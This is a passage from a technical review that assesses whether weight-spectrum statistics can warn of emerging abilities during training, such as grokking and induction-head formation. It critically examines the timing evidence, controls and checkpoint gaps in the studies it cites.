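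Even for a gradual transition, a monitor would need frequent checkpoints. Most of Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to measure a recovery that takes a few hundred steps. A change in batch size or learning rate would also alter the noise in the weight updates, which would change the variance of the weights even if the loss basin stayed the same.

### What trained networks look like

Some real networks develop a bulk with a few outliers. In *Impact of classification difficulty on the weight matrices spectra in Deep Learning*, Meng and Yao (2021) trained small classifiers on artificial data and varied how easy the classes were to tell apart. With eight classes, all the outliers were hidden in the bulk when the classes were hardest to separate. As the task became easier, seven emerged together, matching the number of independent differences between eight class averages. An eighth, related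 to the overall average, moved in and out of the bulk. These results compare finished networks, so they support the link between outliers and learned patterns but give little evidence about timing.

The rest of the spectrum still looked like random noise on easy data, but on hard data it developed a heavy tail, with many singular values well past the edge that noise alone would produce. Meng and Yao found heavy tails more often on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, than on handwritten digits. This is a problem for monitoring, because the random-matrix threshold is least reliable on the harder tasks.

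*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) follows the spectrum during training. Its theory drops the assumption that the pattern is independent of the noise, which can't be true in a trained network because the random starting weights influence every update. The theory predicts when the first outlier leaves the bulk. For a small nonlinear network with three hidden layers, the predicted path of the outlier matched the measured one. In image classifiers of various widths trained on CIFAR-10, a few outliers left a bulk that otherwise stayed still, as the theory predicts. Meng and Yao instead saw heavy tails on the same dataset, so the network's width and setup presumably matter as well as the task.

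The timing of outliers also depends on the set-up. Lauditi and colleagues found that, in deep linear networks, outliers emerged at similar times in narrow and wide networks under one way of scaling the starting weights and learning rate with width. Under another common scaling, the timing varied strongly with width. An alarm calibrated on a small model could therefore be wrong for a larger one, even if both learned the same patterns.

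The theory failed on larger tasks. In a network trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, the bulk shifted towards smaller values and a tail grew beyond its old edge. GPT-style language models with six layers and widths from 192 to 1,536, trained on 4 billion tokens of web text, departed further from the theory. Their final spectra didn't look like a fixed bulk with a limited number of outliers.

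Lauditi and colleagues think training can change a language model's weight matrices along many directions at once because the model has so many possible outputs. Training a classifier with ten labels adds only a few patterns to each matrix. A language model chooses among about 50,000 tokens, far more than the 768 dimensions of one of their mid-sized models, so training can change a large share of the matrix's directions together. They reproduced this kind of change in a linear network with many outputs, but could solve that network for only a single training step.

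Larger pretrained transformers also depart from the random-matrix bulk, but unevenly. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reports that query matrices deviate the most, and that block 20 of one model had many more large outliers than block 2. A single threshold would therefore raise far more alarms for some matrices than for others. When many values already lie past the edge of the bulk, one more is weak evidence of a new ability. For a language model, it probably makes more sense to compare each matrix with its own earlier checkpoints than with random noise.

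## Do weight-only signals run ahead of sudden generalisation in small models?

The most positive evidence for a weight-only warning comes from a series of papers Yongzhong Xu released between February and April 2026. Most of it concerns grokking, which is a good test case because training accuracy is already perfect before the model generalises and so can't be used to predict the change.

### How the method works

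Xu takes W + 1 successive checkpoints and subtracts each from the next, which gives W updates, each with one number for each of the model's p weights. Xu then stacks the updates into a matrix with W rows and p columns and finds its singular values. For large models, it is quicker to find the eigenvalues of the W by W Gram matrix, which holds the inner products of the updates with one another. These eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values. With W = 10, the spectrum has ten numbers, however large the model is.

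Suppose a network with two weights makes the updates (2, 1) and (2, −1):

```
Gram matrix  =  [ 5  3 ]      eigenvalues       8     and  2
                [ 3  5 ]      singular values   2.83  and  1.41
```

Both updates move two units along the first axis, while their movements along the second cancel out. The ratio of the singular values is 2 because the steady movement is twice as large as the wobble. In a longer window, Xu computes the ratio of each singular value to the next and calls the position of the largest ratio the spectral edge. The grokking papers mostly follow a related number, g₂₃, the difference between the second and third eigenvalues of the Gram matrix.

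A shrinking gap could matter because the Davis-Kahan theorem limits how far a singular direction can turn when the matrix changes slightly, and that limit is inversely proportional to the gap. If the gap falls to a fortieth of its size, the same change could turn the direction up to forty times as far. According to Xu, the main directions of movement become unstable before the network generalises, and then a single direction dominates.

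Random projection reduces the storage the method requires by multiplying each update by a fixed random matrix, which turns p numbers into d. This nearly preserves the inner products between updates, which are all that is used to build the Gram matrix. Xu recommends d = 10W, so for a model with 70 billion parameters and W = 20, a developer would keep 200 numbers per checkpoint. For a model shaped like Llama 3 405B, the multiplication would take about 1.6 × 10^14 operations, as many as estimating the largest singular value of every matrix.

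The projection also introduces errors. With d = 10W, the ratio was off by 7.4% on average and 20.2% at worst in a language model with 51 million parameters, and by 5.7% on average in one with 124 million. The ratio that Xu follows averages only about 1.08 in the larger model, so the average error there is nearly as large as the ratio's distance from 1. Keeping five times as many numbers reduced the average error to about 3% in both models.

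### The grokking runs

For the main task in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 parameters to combine two numbers from 0 to 96 and give the remainder after division by 97. Xu trained three networks, differing only in their seeds, on each of four operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b². Each network trained on half of the possible pairs. The networks reached 90% accuracy on the unseen pairs after an average of 1,900 to 3,400 steps, depending on the operation. In all 12 runs, g₂₃ was 15 to 110 times smaller when the network generalised than at its earlier peak.

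*Spectral Edge Dynamics* extends the count to 24 runs. In six of the added runs, a single network learned two or three arithmetic operations at once. Three others used bracket matching, in which a network with about 150,000 parameters must give the nesting depth at each position in a string of 24 brackets, after training on only 50 strings. The last three used SCAN, in which a network with about 1.5 million parameters must translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. All 24 runs generalised, and Xu reports that the gap changed before generalisation in every one.

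The length of the lead is less clear. Xu gives it as 600 to 1,700 steps, but this range combines two signals. One is the commutator defect, which measures how much the weights depend on the order in which the network trains on two batches. Its lead was 600 to 1,600 steps, with a mean of 1,117 over the 12 arithmetic runs. The commutator defect needs training data, so it is not a weight-only signal. It also rose to 30 to 50 times its starting level in networks that never generalised.

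The 1,700-step lead comes from a single addition run, in which the gap between the second and third singular values of a query matrix narrowed at step 1,400 and the network generalised at step 3,100. According to Xu, the narrowing usually comes about 1,000 steps before generalisation. This gap is measured from weights alone, but it differs from the Gram-matrix gap used for the count of 24 out of 24.

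For the Gram matrix, Xu compares the gap's early peak with its value at the step where the network generalised, which is possible only once that step is known. A live monitor would need a threshold set in advance, which is hard to choose because the gap shrank 110-fold in one arithmetic run but only 4.5-fold in one bracket run.

To serve as a warning, the reading also has to be available before the network generalises. For the bracket networks, Xu used windows of three updates. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* describes saving the weights on this task every 200 steps. At that spacing, the first window isn't complete until step 600, which is when one of the three networks generalised. Xu reports a 48-fold fall between two windows for this network, so at least one of them must include updates from after it generalised.

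### The exception among the controls

*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) has the fullest set of controls for the arithmetic tasks. It includes two operations that these networks fail to learn, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab. Xu trained networks on all six operations with and without weight decay, using three seeds for each combination, for a total of 36 runs. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, and grokking on these tasks almost always depends on it.

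| Operations | Weight decay | Runs | Runs in which the gap fell sharply | Mean factor by which it fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four that the networks can learn | Yes | 12 | 12 | 40 |
| Four that the networks can learn | No | 12 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Two that they fail to learn | Yes | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Two that they fail to learn | No | 6 | 0 | 1.1 |

The signal therefore appeared in 12 of 12 grokking runs and 1 of 24 controls. Xu's papers give conflicting accounts of the one exception. In this table, it is a run with weight decay, on an operation the network never learned, in which the gap fell around step 41,700. The earlier arithmetic paper places the event at step 41,700 in a run without weight decay that generalised very late. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* also describes a late success without weight decay and names the operation as x² + y², yet its summary claims no false positives. *The Lifecycle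 of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) reports that none of the 24 runs without weight decay generalised.

The signal was a false alarm if the network never learned its operation, but correct if it generalised late without weight decay. In the second case, this may be the most informative run, because weight decay could not have caused the gap to fall. The averages in the table don't settle which happened. Six runs with a mean of 1.5 total 9, and twelve with a mean of 1.2 total 14.4. Both totals are too small to include a 15-fold fall, so the table must exclude this run or measure it over a different period. Late generalisation seems more likely, since two papers describe it and one names the operation, but only the training log could confirm it.

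The figure of 1 in 24 in *Spectral Edge Dynamics* refers to a different set of controls, and it favours the method. The set includes six bracket and SCAN runs without weight decay. None generalised, but the gap shrank in these too. Xu doesn't count them because the decline was gradual, whereas in the grokking runs it was concentrated around the moment of generalisation. That distinction is much harder to draw while the gap is still falling than on a finished graph.

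### What weight decay does to the comparison

Of the 24 controls in the table, 18 have no weight decay, so they differ from the grokking runs both in whether the network generalises and in how its weights are updated at every step. Well before any network generalised, Xu found that the ratio at the spectral edge averaged 1.40 with weight decay and 2.83 without it, and the two ranges did not overlap. A monitor could therefore tell the two groups apart early on, but it might only be detecting whether the developer had turned on weight decay.

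Xu later measured how much weight decay contributes to the signal. The optimizer in these runs, AdamW, makes updates that split exactly into two parts:

```
update  =  (part from the gradient)  -  (learning rate) × (weight decay) × (current weights)
```

In the bracket and SCAN runs, Xu projected the gradient and weight-decay parts of the movement onto the leading direction of the Gram matrix. Before the networks generalised, the gradient supplied 97.6% of the movement's energy (its squared size) in that direction for brackets and 88.7% for SCAN. When they generalised, the gradient's share was down to 5.3% for brackets and 0.2% for SCAN, and weight decay supplied the rest.

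By the time these networks generalised, then, the leading direction mostly reflected their shrinking weights. Xu also reports that the gradient and weight decay push the same way along this direction in every run that generalised and in none of the controls. But the controls had no weight decay, so this alignment was impossible in them, whatever the network was learning.

Weight decay also keeps changing the weight spectrum after the ability has formed. When Xu switched it off in a bracket network that had already generalised, accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 98.2% when it was left on. The network kept its ability without weight decay, which had been widening the gap in its weight spectrum, so a wider gap at a later checkpoint doesn't mean a stronger ability.

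Xu has evidence that the leading directions matter to the network. Removing the top two from the attention weights of the bracket networks lowered accuracy by 26 to 62 percentage points, while removing two random directions had no measurable effect. But weight decay moves the weights straight towards zero, so a direction dominated by weight decay probably lies along nearly the same line as the weight vector. Removing that direction could delete a large part of the attention weights, whereas removing a random one deletes almost nothing. A fairer control would delete an equally large part of the weights in both cases.

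The early part of the signal may still be useful. Most of the leading movement came from the gradient before generalisation, and at least in the arithmetic runs, the gap started to narrow in that period. The best controls are the six runs that kept weight decay but used operations the networks could not learn. The gap stayed open in at least five of them, which is evidence that weight decay alone doesn't close it. But with only six runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence, even if none of them gave a false alarm and all six were independent.

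### The gap inside the query matrices

The spectrum of a single weight matrix is simpler to monitor than the spectrum of updates, but its timing depends on the task. In the addition run with the 1,700-step lead, the top two singular values of the query matrix were almost equal at step 1,700, but one was clearly dominant by step 2,800, which was 300 steps before the network generalised.

On brackets and SCAN, this gap opened too late to be a warning. According to *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, the ratio of the top two values was only 1.02 to 1.19 when the six networks generalised. Weight decay later raised it to between 1,756 and 3,187 for brackets and between 6.3 and 12.4 for SCAN. In the controls without weight decay, the ratio stayed below 1.2 for brackets and 1.1 for SCAN, so at generalisation it could not have distinguished the networks that succeeded from those that never would.

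Another weight-only measure has a similar problem. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* tracks how much of the weights' movement since the start of training lies along a single direction. This share started to fall before generalisation on arithmetic and bracket tasks but only afterwards on SCAN, so a developer watching for an unknown ability would not know which order to expect.

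### Which comes first in language models

Xu also applied the method to two language models. One had 51 million parameters and was trained in four runs on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. The other was the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which Xu followed through the end of its pretraining and then through further training on a second collection of web text. Xu tested whether the ratio at the spectral edge changes before the validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) does. These models don't grok, and Xu didn't look for any particular ability.

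In all four runs of the smaller model, the ratio rose from about 1.2 to a peak between 1.58 and 1.91, stayed high, and then fell below 1.2 at around step 7,500. Validation loss made 70–80% of its improvement while the ratio was rising. It levelled off at about the same time as the ratio fell, or at most 200 steps later.

To find which changed first, Xu shifted one curve against the other and looked for the strongest correlation. The answer depended on the length of the window:

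| Model | Updates in window (W) | Training steps covered | Which comes first | Strength of correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 million | 10 | 2,000 | Loss, by one checkpoint | 0.74 |
| 51 million | 15 | 3,000 | Loss, by two | 0.09 |
| 51 million | 20 | 4,000 | Ratio, by one | 0.55 |
| 51 million | 25 | 5,000 | Ratio, by four | 0.15 |
| 124 million | 10 | 2,000 | Loss, by one | 0.87 |
| 124 million | 20 | 4,000 | Neither | 0.80 |
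| 124 million | 30 | 6,000 | Ratio, by two | 0.88 |

The analyst chooses the window length, so these results don't establish that the signal leads. For the larger model, Xu also picked whichever ratio correlated best with the loss, which was σ₃/σ₄ in the shortest window but σ₁/σ₂ in the other two. For the smaller model, the correlation of 0.74 comes from one seed, and the other three seeds gave 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* also uses windows of ten updates on the smaller model but reports that the loss leads by about five window positions.

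Xu attributes the reversal to longer windows taking in more of the training history, but averaging over more of the past normally makes a signal react later. The way the windows are dated could be part of the explanation. Xu's definition labels each window by its first update, although the reading can be computed only after the last. If the analysis used those labels, longer windows would seem to react earlier because they include more of what happened after the labelled date. With W = 30, a window covers 6,000 steps, so a lead of two checkpoints (400 steps) counted from its start would give no warning.

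Granger tests, which measure whether the past of one series improves predictions of another, also gave mixed results. For the larger model, the evidence strongly favoured the loss as the predictor at W = 10 and favoured the ratio at W = 20. At W = 30 there was evidence in both directions, but it was stronger for the loss, even though the correlations suggest that the ratio leads there. Xu warns that there are only about 50 checkpoints to test.

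A change in the ratio also doesn't mean the same thing throughout training. In the larger model, the ratio and the loss moved in opposite directions late in pretraining, together after the training data changed, and in opposite directions again as the model began to overfit. Xu acknowledges that the method has no practical advantage over measuring validation loss at this scale, but expects it to be more useful where the loss is uninformative, as in grokking.

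### A collapse that training accuracy hides

Weight statistics can also reveal that a network is losing an ability. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* describes a small network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps, far longer than usual. Without weight decay, its accuracy on new images peaked at about a million steps and later fell to about 50%, while its accuracy on the training images stayed perfect. The accuracy of a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition also fell, from 97% to 68% on unseen examples.

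The collapse was visible in copies of the layers whose weights had been shuffled. Shuffling destroys any pattern in how the weights are arranged, so if an eigenvalue is still far above the range expected from noise, a few individual weights have probably become extremely large. In the digit network's first layer, one weight about 42 times the typical size would be enough to produce such an eigenvalue. The shuffled first layer had no outlying eigenvalues at 100,000 steps or at a million, and an average of 7.5 at 10 million. The original layer's leading singular direction had also come to resemble a digit, which suggests that the network was memorising particular images.

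This is a better case for weight-only monitoring than most, because the weights change while training accuracy gives no sign of the collapse. It is weaker evidence of early warning, because the number of outliers rose as accuracy on new images began to fall, although in one example a single outlier appeared just before the collapse. The power-law exponent α, the method's second signal, fell below its supposed limit of 2 only after accuracy had dropped substantially.

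Neither signal has a simple relationship to the damage. With a little weight decay, the digit network still developed two outliers in its first layer and one in its second, but its accuracy on new images declined only slightly. In modular addition, α rose during the collapse instead of falling. An unusually large number of layers in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI, have an α below 2, though both models work.

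## Do they run ahead of induction heads in language models?

Induction heads allow a more direct test than a language model's validation loss, because researchers know which matrices implement the mechanism and can measure at any checkpoint whether a head already behaves like an induction head. They can then check whether a weight statistic changes before that behavior appears.

### Two scores built from eigenvalues

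An induction head finds the right earlier token and then copies it. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues used one weight-based score for each step. Both scores use eigenvalues rather than singular values because the sign of an eigenvalue shows whether a matrix maps a direction onto itself or onto its opposite.

The copying score expresses the eigenvalue test for copying heads as a single number, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values:

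```
copying score  =  (λ1 + λ2 + ...) / (|λ1| + |λ2| + ...)
```

The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, −1 if all are negative, and near 0 for a random matrix. The earlier example matrix, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), has eigenvalues 3 and 5, so it scores 1. Swapping its rows leaves the singular values unchanged but changes the eigenvalues to 6.36 and −2.36, which lowers the score to 0.46.

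The QK trace measures whether a head can use information about previous tokens. Olsson and colleagues multiplied the head's QK matrix by the OV matrix of each head in an earlier layer, with the token embeddings on both sides. Each product is a table of how well each current token matches each token that the earlier head might have passed on. Induction requires every token to match itself, which gives large positive eigenvalues. They weighted the tables by how closely each earlier head behaves like a previous-token head, added them up and took the sum of the eigenvalues. To measure that behaviour, they ran the model on an example text, so the QK trace is not strictly a weight-only signal.

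Olsson and colleagues compared both scores with behaviour in small attention-only models. The copying score correlated well with how much a head raised the probability of the tokens it attended to. The trace correlated well with the prefix-matching score, the share of a head's attention that goes to the right place on repeated random tokens. They plotted the trace over training for models of up to six layers, with and without MLPs. For their larger models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, they showed only the prefix-matching score.

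Their small models could have been used to test timing, because induction heads formed between about 1 and 3 billion tokens into training, and saving a snapshot every 50 steps gives around 40 snapshots in that period. But they were studying whether induction heads explain in-context learning, and did not report whether the trace rises before the behaviour appears.

The plots show that a change in the training settings can disturb such a score. Weight decay went down at step 4,750, well after the heads had formed, and the trace bends at that point. The trace is also based on one version of the mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another, in which an earlier head finds a previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and a later head shifts that position forward by one. The score could miss heads that work this way.

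Neither score requires a prohibitive amount of compute. *ReDeEP* (2024), which uses copying heads to detect false statements by language models, describes the eigenvalue calculation as computationally demanding for large models and estimates the result from the trace. However, a product AB has the same nonzero eigenvalues as BA, so reordering the matrices reduces the problem to a matrix the size of the head dimension, usually 64 or 128 on each side.

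### A signature that arrives with the behaviour

The most direct evidence on timing comes from Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*. Li studied the eigenvalues of the QK matrix itself. If that matrix is symmetric, two positions give the same score whichever of them does the looking. An asymmetric matrix can treat the two directions differently, and it often has complex eigenvalues, which mean that it rotates some directions as well as stretching them. Li measures the rotational share:

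```
rotational share  =  sum of |imaginary part of λ|  /  sum of |λ|
```

The matrix with rows (3, −4) and (4, 3) has eigenvalues 3 + 4i and 3 − 4i, each with absolute value 5, so its rotational share is 0.8. The matrix with rows (5, 0) and (0, 5) has a share of zero. Both matrices stretch every direction by a factor of five, so their singular values are identical.

A high rotational share can occur without learning, since random weights already give about 0.61, which Li calls the Ginibre baseline. Li also built a stricter baseline for GPT-2 by keeping each head's singular values and randomising its directions. Of the model's 144 heads, 141 clearly differed from this baseline in how symmetric or rotational they were. Training had therefore arranged the directions in ways that cannot be seen from the singular values alone.

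A previous-token head looks different in the weights depending on how the model encodes position. Pythia and Llama models use RoPE, which rotates parts of the query and key vectors by an angle that grows with a token's position. Li took the five strongest previous-token heads in each of seven models and ranked them among all the heads by rotational share. Their median rank was between the 79th and 89th percentiles in the three models with RoPE, and between the 14th and 26th in the four without it. A model that adds a learned vector for each position can find the previous token by matching neighbouring position vectors, which needs no rotation. A developer would have to know how a model encodes position before deciding whether a high or low rotational share is interesting.

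For models with RoPE, Li uses a second measure that is closer to the mechanism. At each rotation speed, the QK weights split into a part that scores a token one place back the same as one place ahead, and a part that scores them differently. The measure, called the directional share, is the second part's share of the total squared size. Random weights give 0.5. When Li removed the second part from one previous-token head in Pythia-410m, the loss on an induction task rose from 0.52 to 2.24.

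To see when the signature appears, Li measured 22 public checkpoints each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. In each model, Li picked out the main previous-token head at the end of training and traced it backwards. Training falls into three periods:

| Period | Training tokens | Behaviour of the main previous-token head | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before formation | 0 to 0.5 billion | Score of about 0.01 | Every head is at the random baseline |
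| Formation | 1 to 4 billion | Score of 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000 | The head's directional share moves from the 3rd–4th percentile to the 90th–99th between the same two checkpoints |
| After formation | 4 to 300 billion | Already in place | The median rotational share of all heads falls from 0.61 to about 0.40 in one model and 0.45 in the other |

Induction, in-context learning and the connection between the previous-token head and the induction heads all came later, during the formation period. The results for the two models are very similar, including the same score of 0.37 at step 512. But Pythia models of different sizes train on the same data in the same order, so these results are not fully independent.

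Li found that the signature appears at the same time as the behaviour, not before it. The other heads lose their rotational structure after the circuit forms, and Li could not identify the future previous-token head from the weights before it formed. Li wrote down the three questions behind these findings before downloading any checkpoints.

The third period helps to explain this failure. At the start of training, every head's rotational share is at the random baseline. In a finished Pythia model, previous-token heads stand out largely because they have stayed near that baseline while the other heads have moved away from it. The directional share of previous-token heads rises only from 0.500 to 0.578 over the whole run, so a plot of the raw value would show little when such a head forms.

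The future induction head ranked near the bottom at step 512 in both models, but this low rank is not a convincing precursor. A rule based on it would be derived from the same data it was meant to explain, and would pick out a dozen or more of the 384 heads in Pythia-410m. It would also come too late, because the behaviour had already begun by step 512.

Li also trained small models that could not use these parts of the QK matrix. They still learned induction, but later, so a signature can appear with a behaviour without being essential to it.

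### What the gaps between checkpoints hide

Checkpoints can show which of two changes came first only if at least one checkpoint falls between them. Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, which leaves a gap of about a billion tokens in the middle of the period that matters most for induction.

Which change came first in Li's data therefore depends on the threshold for the behaviour. If a previous-token score of 0.3 counts as present, the behaviour was there by step 512, when the signature still ranked near the bottom, so the signature came second. With a threshold of 0.5, both changes fall between the same two checkpoints and their order is unknown. The signature could then lead by at most 488 steps, or 0.3% of the run. Li's conclusion that neither leads is fair at this resolution, but the data rule out a signature that comes before the first signs of the behaviour.

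Other public models are even less suitable. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) consider Pythia the only available family with early enough checkpoints. They note that the first OLMo checkpoints come after 4 billion tokens, by which point induction heads have probably formed.

A mechanism that forms later in training might be a better test on the existing checkpoints. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) followed seven Pythia models and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads only at around step 16,000. Function-vector heads help a model pick up a task from a few examples. At that stage, a checkpoint every 1,000 steps is frequent enough to reveal a lead of a few thousand steps. But the function-vector score rises gradually until the end of training,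 so there is no obvious moment to predict.

For induction, there is also a forecast that requires no checkpoints at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different batch sizes B and context sizes C (the number of sequences in a batch and the number of tokens in each). They found that the step at which the prefix-matching score starts to climb is roughly

```
step  =  e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)
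```

Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. For Pythia, with batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about step 390. This is between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512 and agrees with the partly formed previous-token head that Li found at step 512.

A correlation over such a wide range can hide sizeable errors in individual forecasts, and the formula doesn't show which heads will form. It also works only because researchers had already watched many models learn induction. Still, a warning based only on weights would have to improve on a date that a developer can calculate before training starts.

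Researchers can save checkpoints more often. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained Pythia-14M to get more checkpoints, saving the weights every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. It used them to study how training examples influence one another and how the heads behave, but did not track QK eigenvalues. Repeating Li's measurements on a new run of Pythia-410m would take fairly few resources. Saving a copy every 10 steps from step 256 to step 1,000 would take about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

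*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) gives the best evidence that a weight statistic can change first, in a much smaller, two-layer model. The statistic is K-composition, the weight-only measure of how strongly a later head reads an earlier head's output. K-composition between the eventual previous-token and induction heads rises gradually from about step 2,000, and its slope changes near step 8,500. The prefix-matching and in-context learning scores change mostly in the later stage. The connection therefore seems to grow before the heads pass the usual behavioural tests, much as a pattern in a linear network grows before the output changes.

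This is a weaker case for early warning because a more sensitive measure that does use data starts to move at about the same time as K-composition. That measure tracks how strongly parts of the model respond to induction patterns in text. It starts rising slowly at around step 2,000, and the rise becomes rapid before step 10,000. Measuring the weights may therefore give earlier warning than the standard test for induction heads, but no earlier than the best available test.

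The analysis also started from heads that the researchers had identified after training. With eight heads in each layer, a monitor would have to pick the right pair out of 64 while the scores were still rising. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) plots K-composition for what appear to be the same four heads. It reports that the induction heads' scores with other first-layer heads fall in later stages. The right pairs may therefore not stand out clearly at first.

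Knowing exactly which weights matter doesn't guarantee an early warning either. In the toy model of *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), 19 numbers calculated from the weights describe all of training. Three of them form the induction head, and training with only those three produces very similar dynamics, if anything slightly faster. Their growth drives the fall in training loss, so anyone watching the loss would see the change too.

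### Output weights in three larger models

Induction in models of about a billion parameters is harder to find in the weights. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu examined 640 attention heads: 128 in Pythia 1B, 256 in OLMo 1B and 256 in OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu calculated three numbers for each head's part of the output matrix W_O: the stable rank, the largest singular value and a measure of how evenly the singular values are spread. Xu then compared these numbers with the diversity of the head's outputs on 2,000 artificial sequences, and with how selectively the head attends to the token that induction requires.

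Across all 640 heads, stable rank correlated with output diversity at +0.32 (+0.16 in Pythia, +0.28 in OLMo and +0.38 in OLMoE). In Pythia, heads with diverse outputs also tended to have a low top singular value (correlation −0.55). This makes sense because a head that writes mainly in one direction can't produce very varied outputs. No weight statistic correlated with induction more strongly than 0.29 in either direction, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation in the ranking.

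This is weak evidence that spectra can't reveal induction heads. Only three or four heads in each finished model pass Xu's test for induction, so a correlation over all heads mostly compares heads unrelated to induction. The output matrix is also a poor choice on its own. Unlike the spectrum of the OV matrix or of the QK matrix that Li used, its spectrum can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.

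The comparison also provides little information about timing. Heads whose outputs became more diverse during training tended to gain stable rank as well, with correlations of +0.30 in Pythia, +0.39 in OLMo and +0.14 in OLMoE. But when Xu followed heads individually, output diversity and stable rank moved together in some and in opposite directions in others, so a monitor could not rely on stable rank to track any one head.

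The same paper does report a spectral signal that comes before induction, but Xu calculates it from activations rather than weights. In Pythia's strongest induction head, output diversity rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head's selectivity was still below 4 at 1.07 billion tokens and had passed the threshold of 50 by the next checkpoint, at 6.3 billion. Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead in tokens.

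The real lead may be much shorter, because the head could have passed the threshold at any point between those last two checkpoints. In a separate calibration on the same model, Xu found a selectivity of 125 in at least one head at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. If that was the same head, the lead was at most fourfold. The signal also rises in heads that end up attending mainly to the first token of a text, so it is not specific to induction. For previous-token heads, it has no lead. Each of the three models comes from a single training run.

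### Finding heads in a finished model

Weight statistics do better when the task is to find heads that already exist. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, use the QK spectrum to find retrieval heads, which look far back in a text for relevant tokens. Their statistic is the effective rank:

```
effective rank  =  exp( - Σ p_k ln p_k ),   with p_k = σ_k / Σ σ
```

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one value makes up 85% of the total and the other three make up 5% each, the effective rank is 1.8. Yang and colleagues expect retrieval heads to have a low effective rank because these heads detect a few specific kinds of match.

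They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by hiding a passkey in a text of 32,000 tokens and letting some heads attend only to the first 128 tokens and the most recent 256. Restricting heads with a high effective rank had little effect, but restricting heads with a low effective rank made accuracy collapse. On a collection of 21 tasks with long texts, models with half of their heads restricted kept 96.5% of their performance on average. The singular values of a QK matrix therefore carry useful information about what a head does, at least for this broad distinction.

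However, the method doesn't transfer easily to a training run. Yang and colleagues rank the heads within each layer and label a fixed share of them as retrieval heads, so their procedure would label half of the heads in an untrained model, although none of them retrieves anything. An alarm needs an absolute threshold that no head passes until the mechanism starts to form.

Weights can also show how heads connect. Li took three known induction heads in GPT-2 and three in Pythia-410m, and ranked every earlier head by its K-composition with each. The known previous-token head ranked first all six times, out of 60 to 176 candidates. This helps map a circuit without running the model, once you know which heads perform induction. But in the Pythia checkpoints, the connection appeared in the same period as the behaviour, so it has not been shown to give early warning.

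Plotting eigenvalues without a ranking or a baseline is much less informative. In *Neural ODE Transformers*, Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) plotted the eigenvalues of QK and OV matrices across layers. They saw no clear pattern in ordinary transformers, which made induction heads hard to identify. They saw a clearer pattern only in their own design, which forces the weights to change smoothly with depth.

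None of these methods has identified a previous-token or induction head before it began to work. Even in finished models, what a mechanism will look like is hard to predict. Li expected induction heads to have strongly directional QK matrices, but in GPT-2 they were more symmetric than other heads. This is because the previous-token head already handles direction, so the induction head only has to match identical tokens. Li could correct the prediction because GPT-2's induction heads were already known.

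## How can a new mechanism form without changing the spectrum?

Spectra may give no early sign of an induction head partly because they contain little of the information in a matrix. An n by n matrix has n² entries but only n singular values. At n = 16,384, the width of Llama 3 405B, the spectrum has 16,384 numbers, 0.006% of the matrix's 268 million entries. The other n² − n numbers needed to specify the matrix describe the directions in which it acts.

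### Changing only the directions

Take a matrix with one dimension for each of the 26 letters. If it copies every letter, all 26 singular values are 1. The spectrum is the same if it replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, or applies any of the about 4 × 10^26 ciphers that only rearrange the alphabet. Eigenvalues distinguish some of these matrices. The copying score falls from 1 for the copying matrix to 0 for the next-letter cipher, but about 10^25 other ciphers have exactly the same eigenvalues as the next-letter cipher.

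Training changes a matrix through many small updates instead of one jump. An update ΔW changes each singular value by approximately

```
change in σ_i  =  u_iᵀ ΔW v_i
```

where v_i is the input direction that goes with σ_i and u_i is the output direction. Only the part of the update that strengthens or weakens the existing link from v_i to u_i counts. Any part that links v_i to a different output turns the directions and, to a first approximation, leaves the spectrum alone. A random update has on average only 1/n of its squared size in the part that counts.

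Real updates aren't random. In the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, almost all the growth strengthens existing links, so a new pattern is easy to see in that theory. A mechanism that connects old directions in new ways would be much harder to detect. The spectrum of successive weight updates, which the grokking experiments used, avoids this problem because rotating the directions still changes the weights. But this spectrum also changes when the directions rotate without producing a new ability.

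### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction, such as "this text is in French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. Their toy model compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

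```
h   =  W x
x'  =  ReLU( Wᵀ h + b )
```

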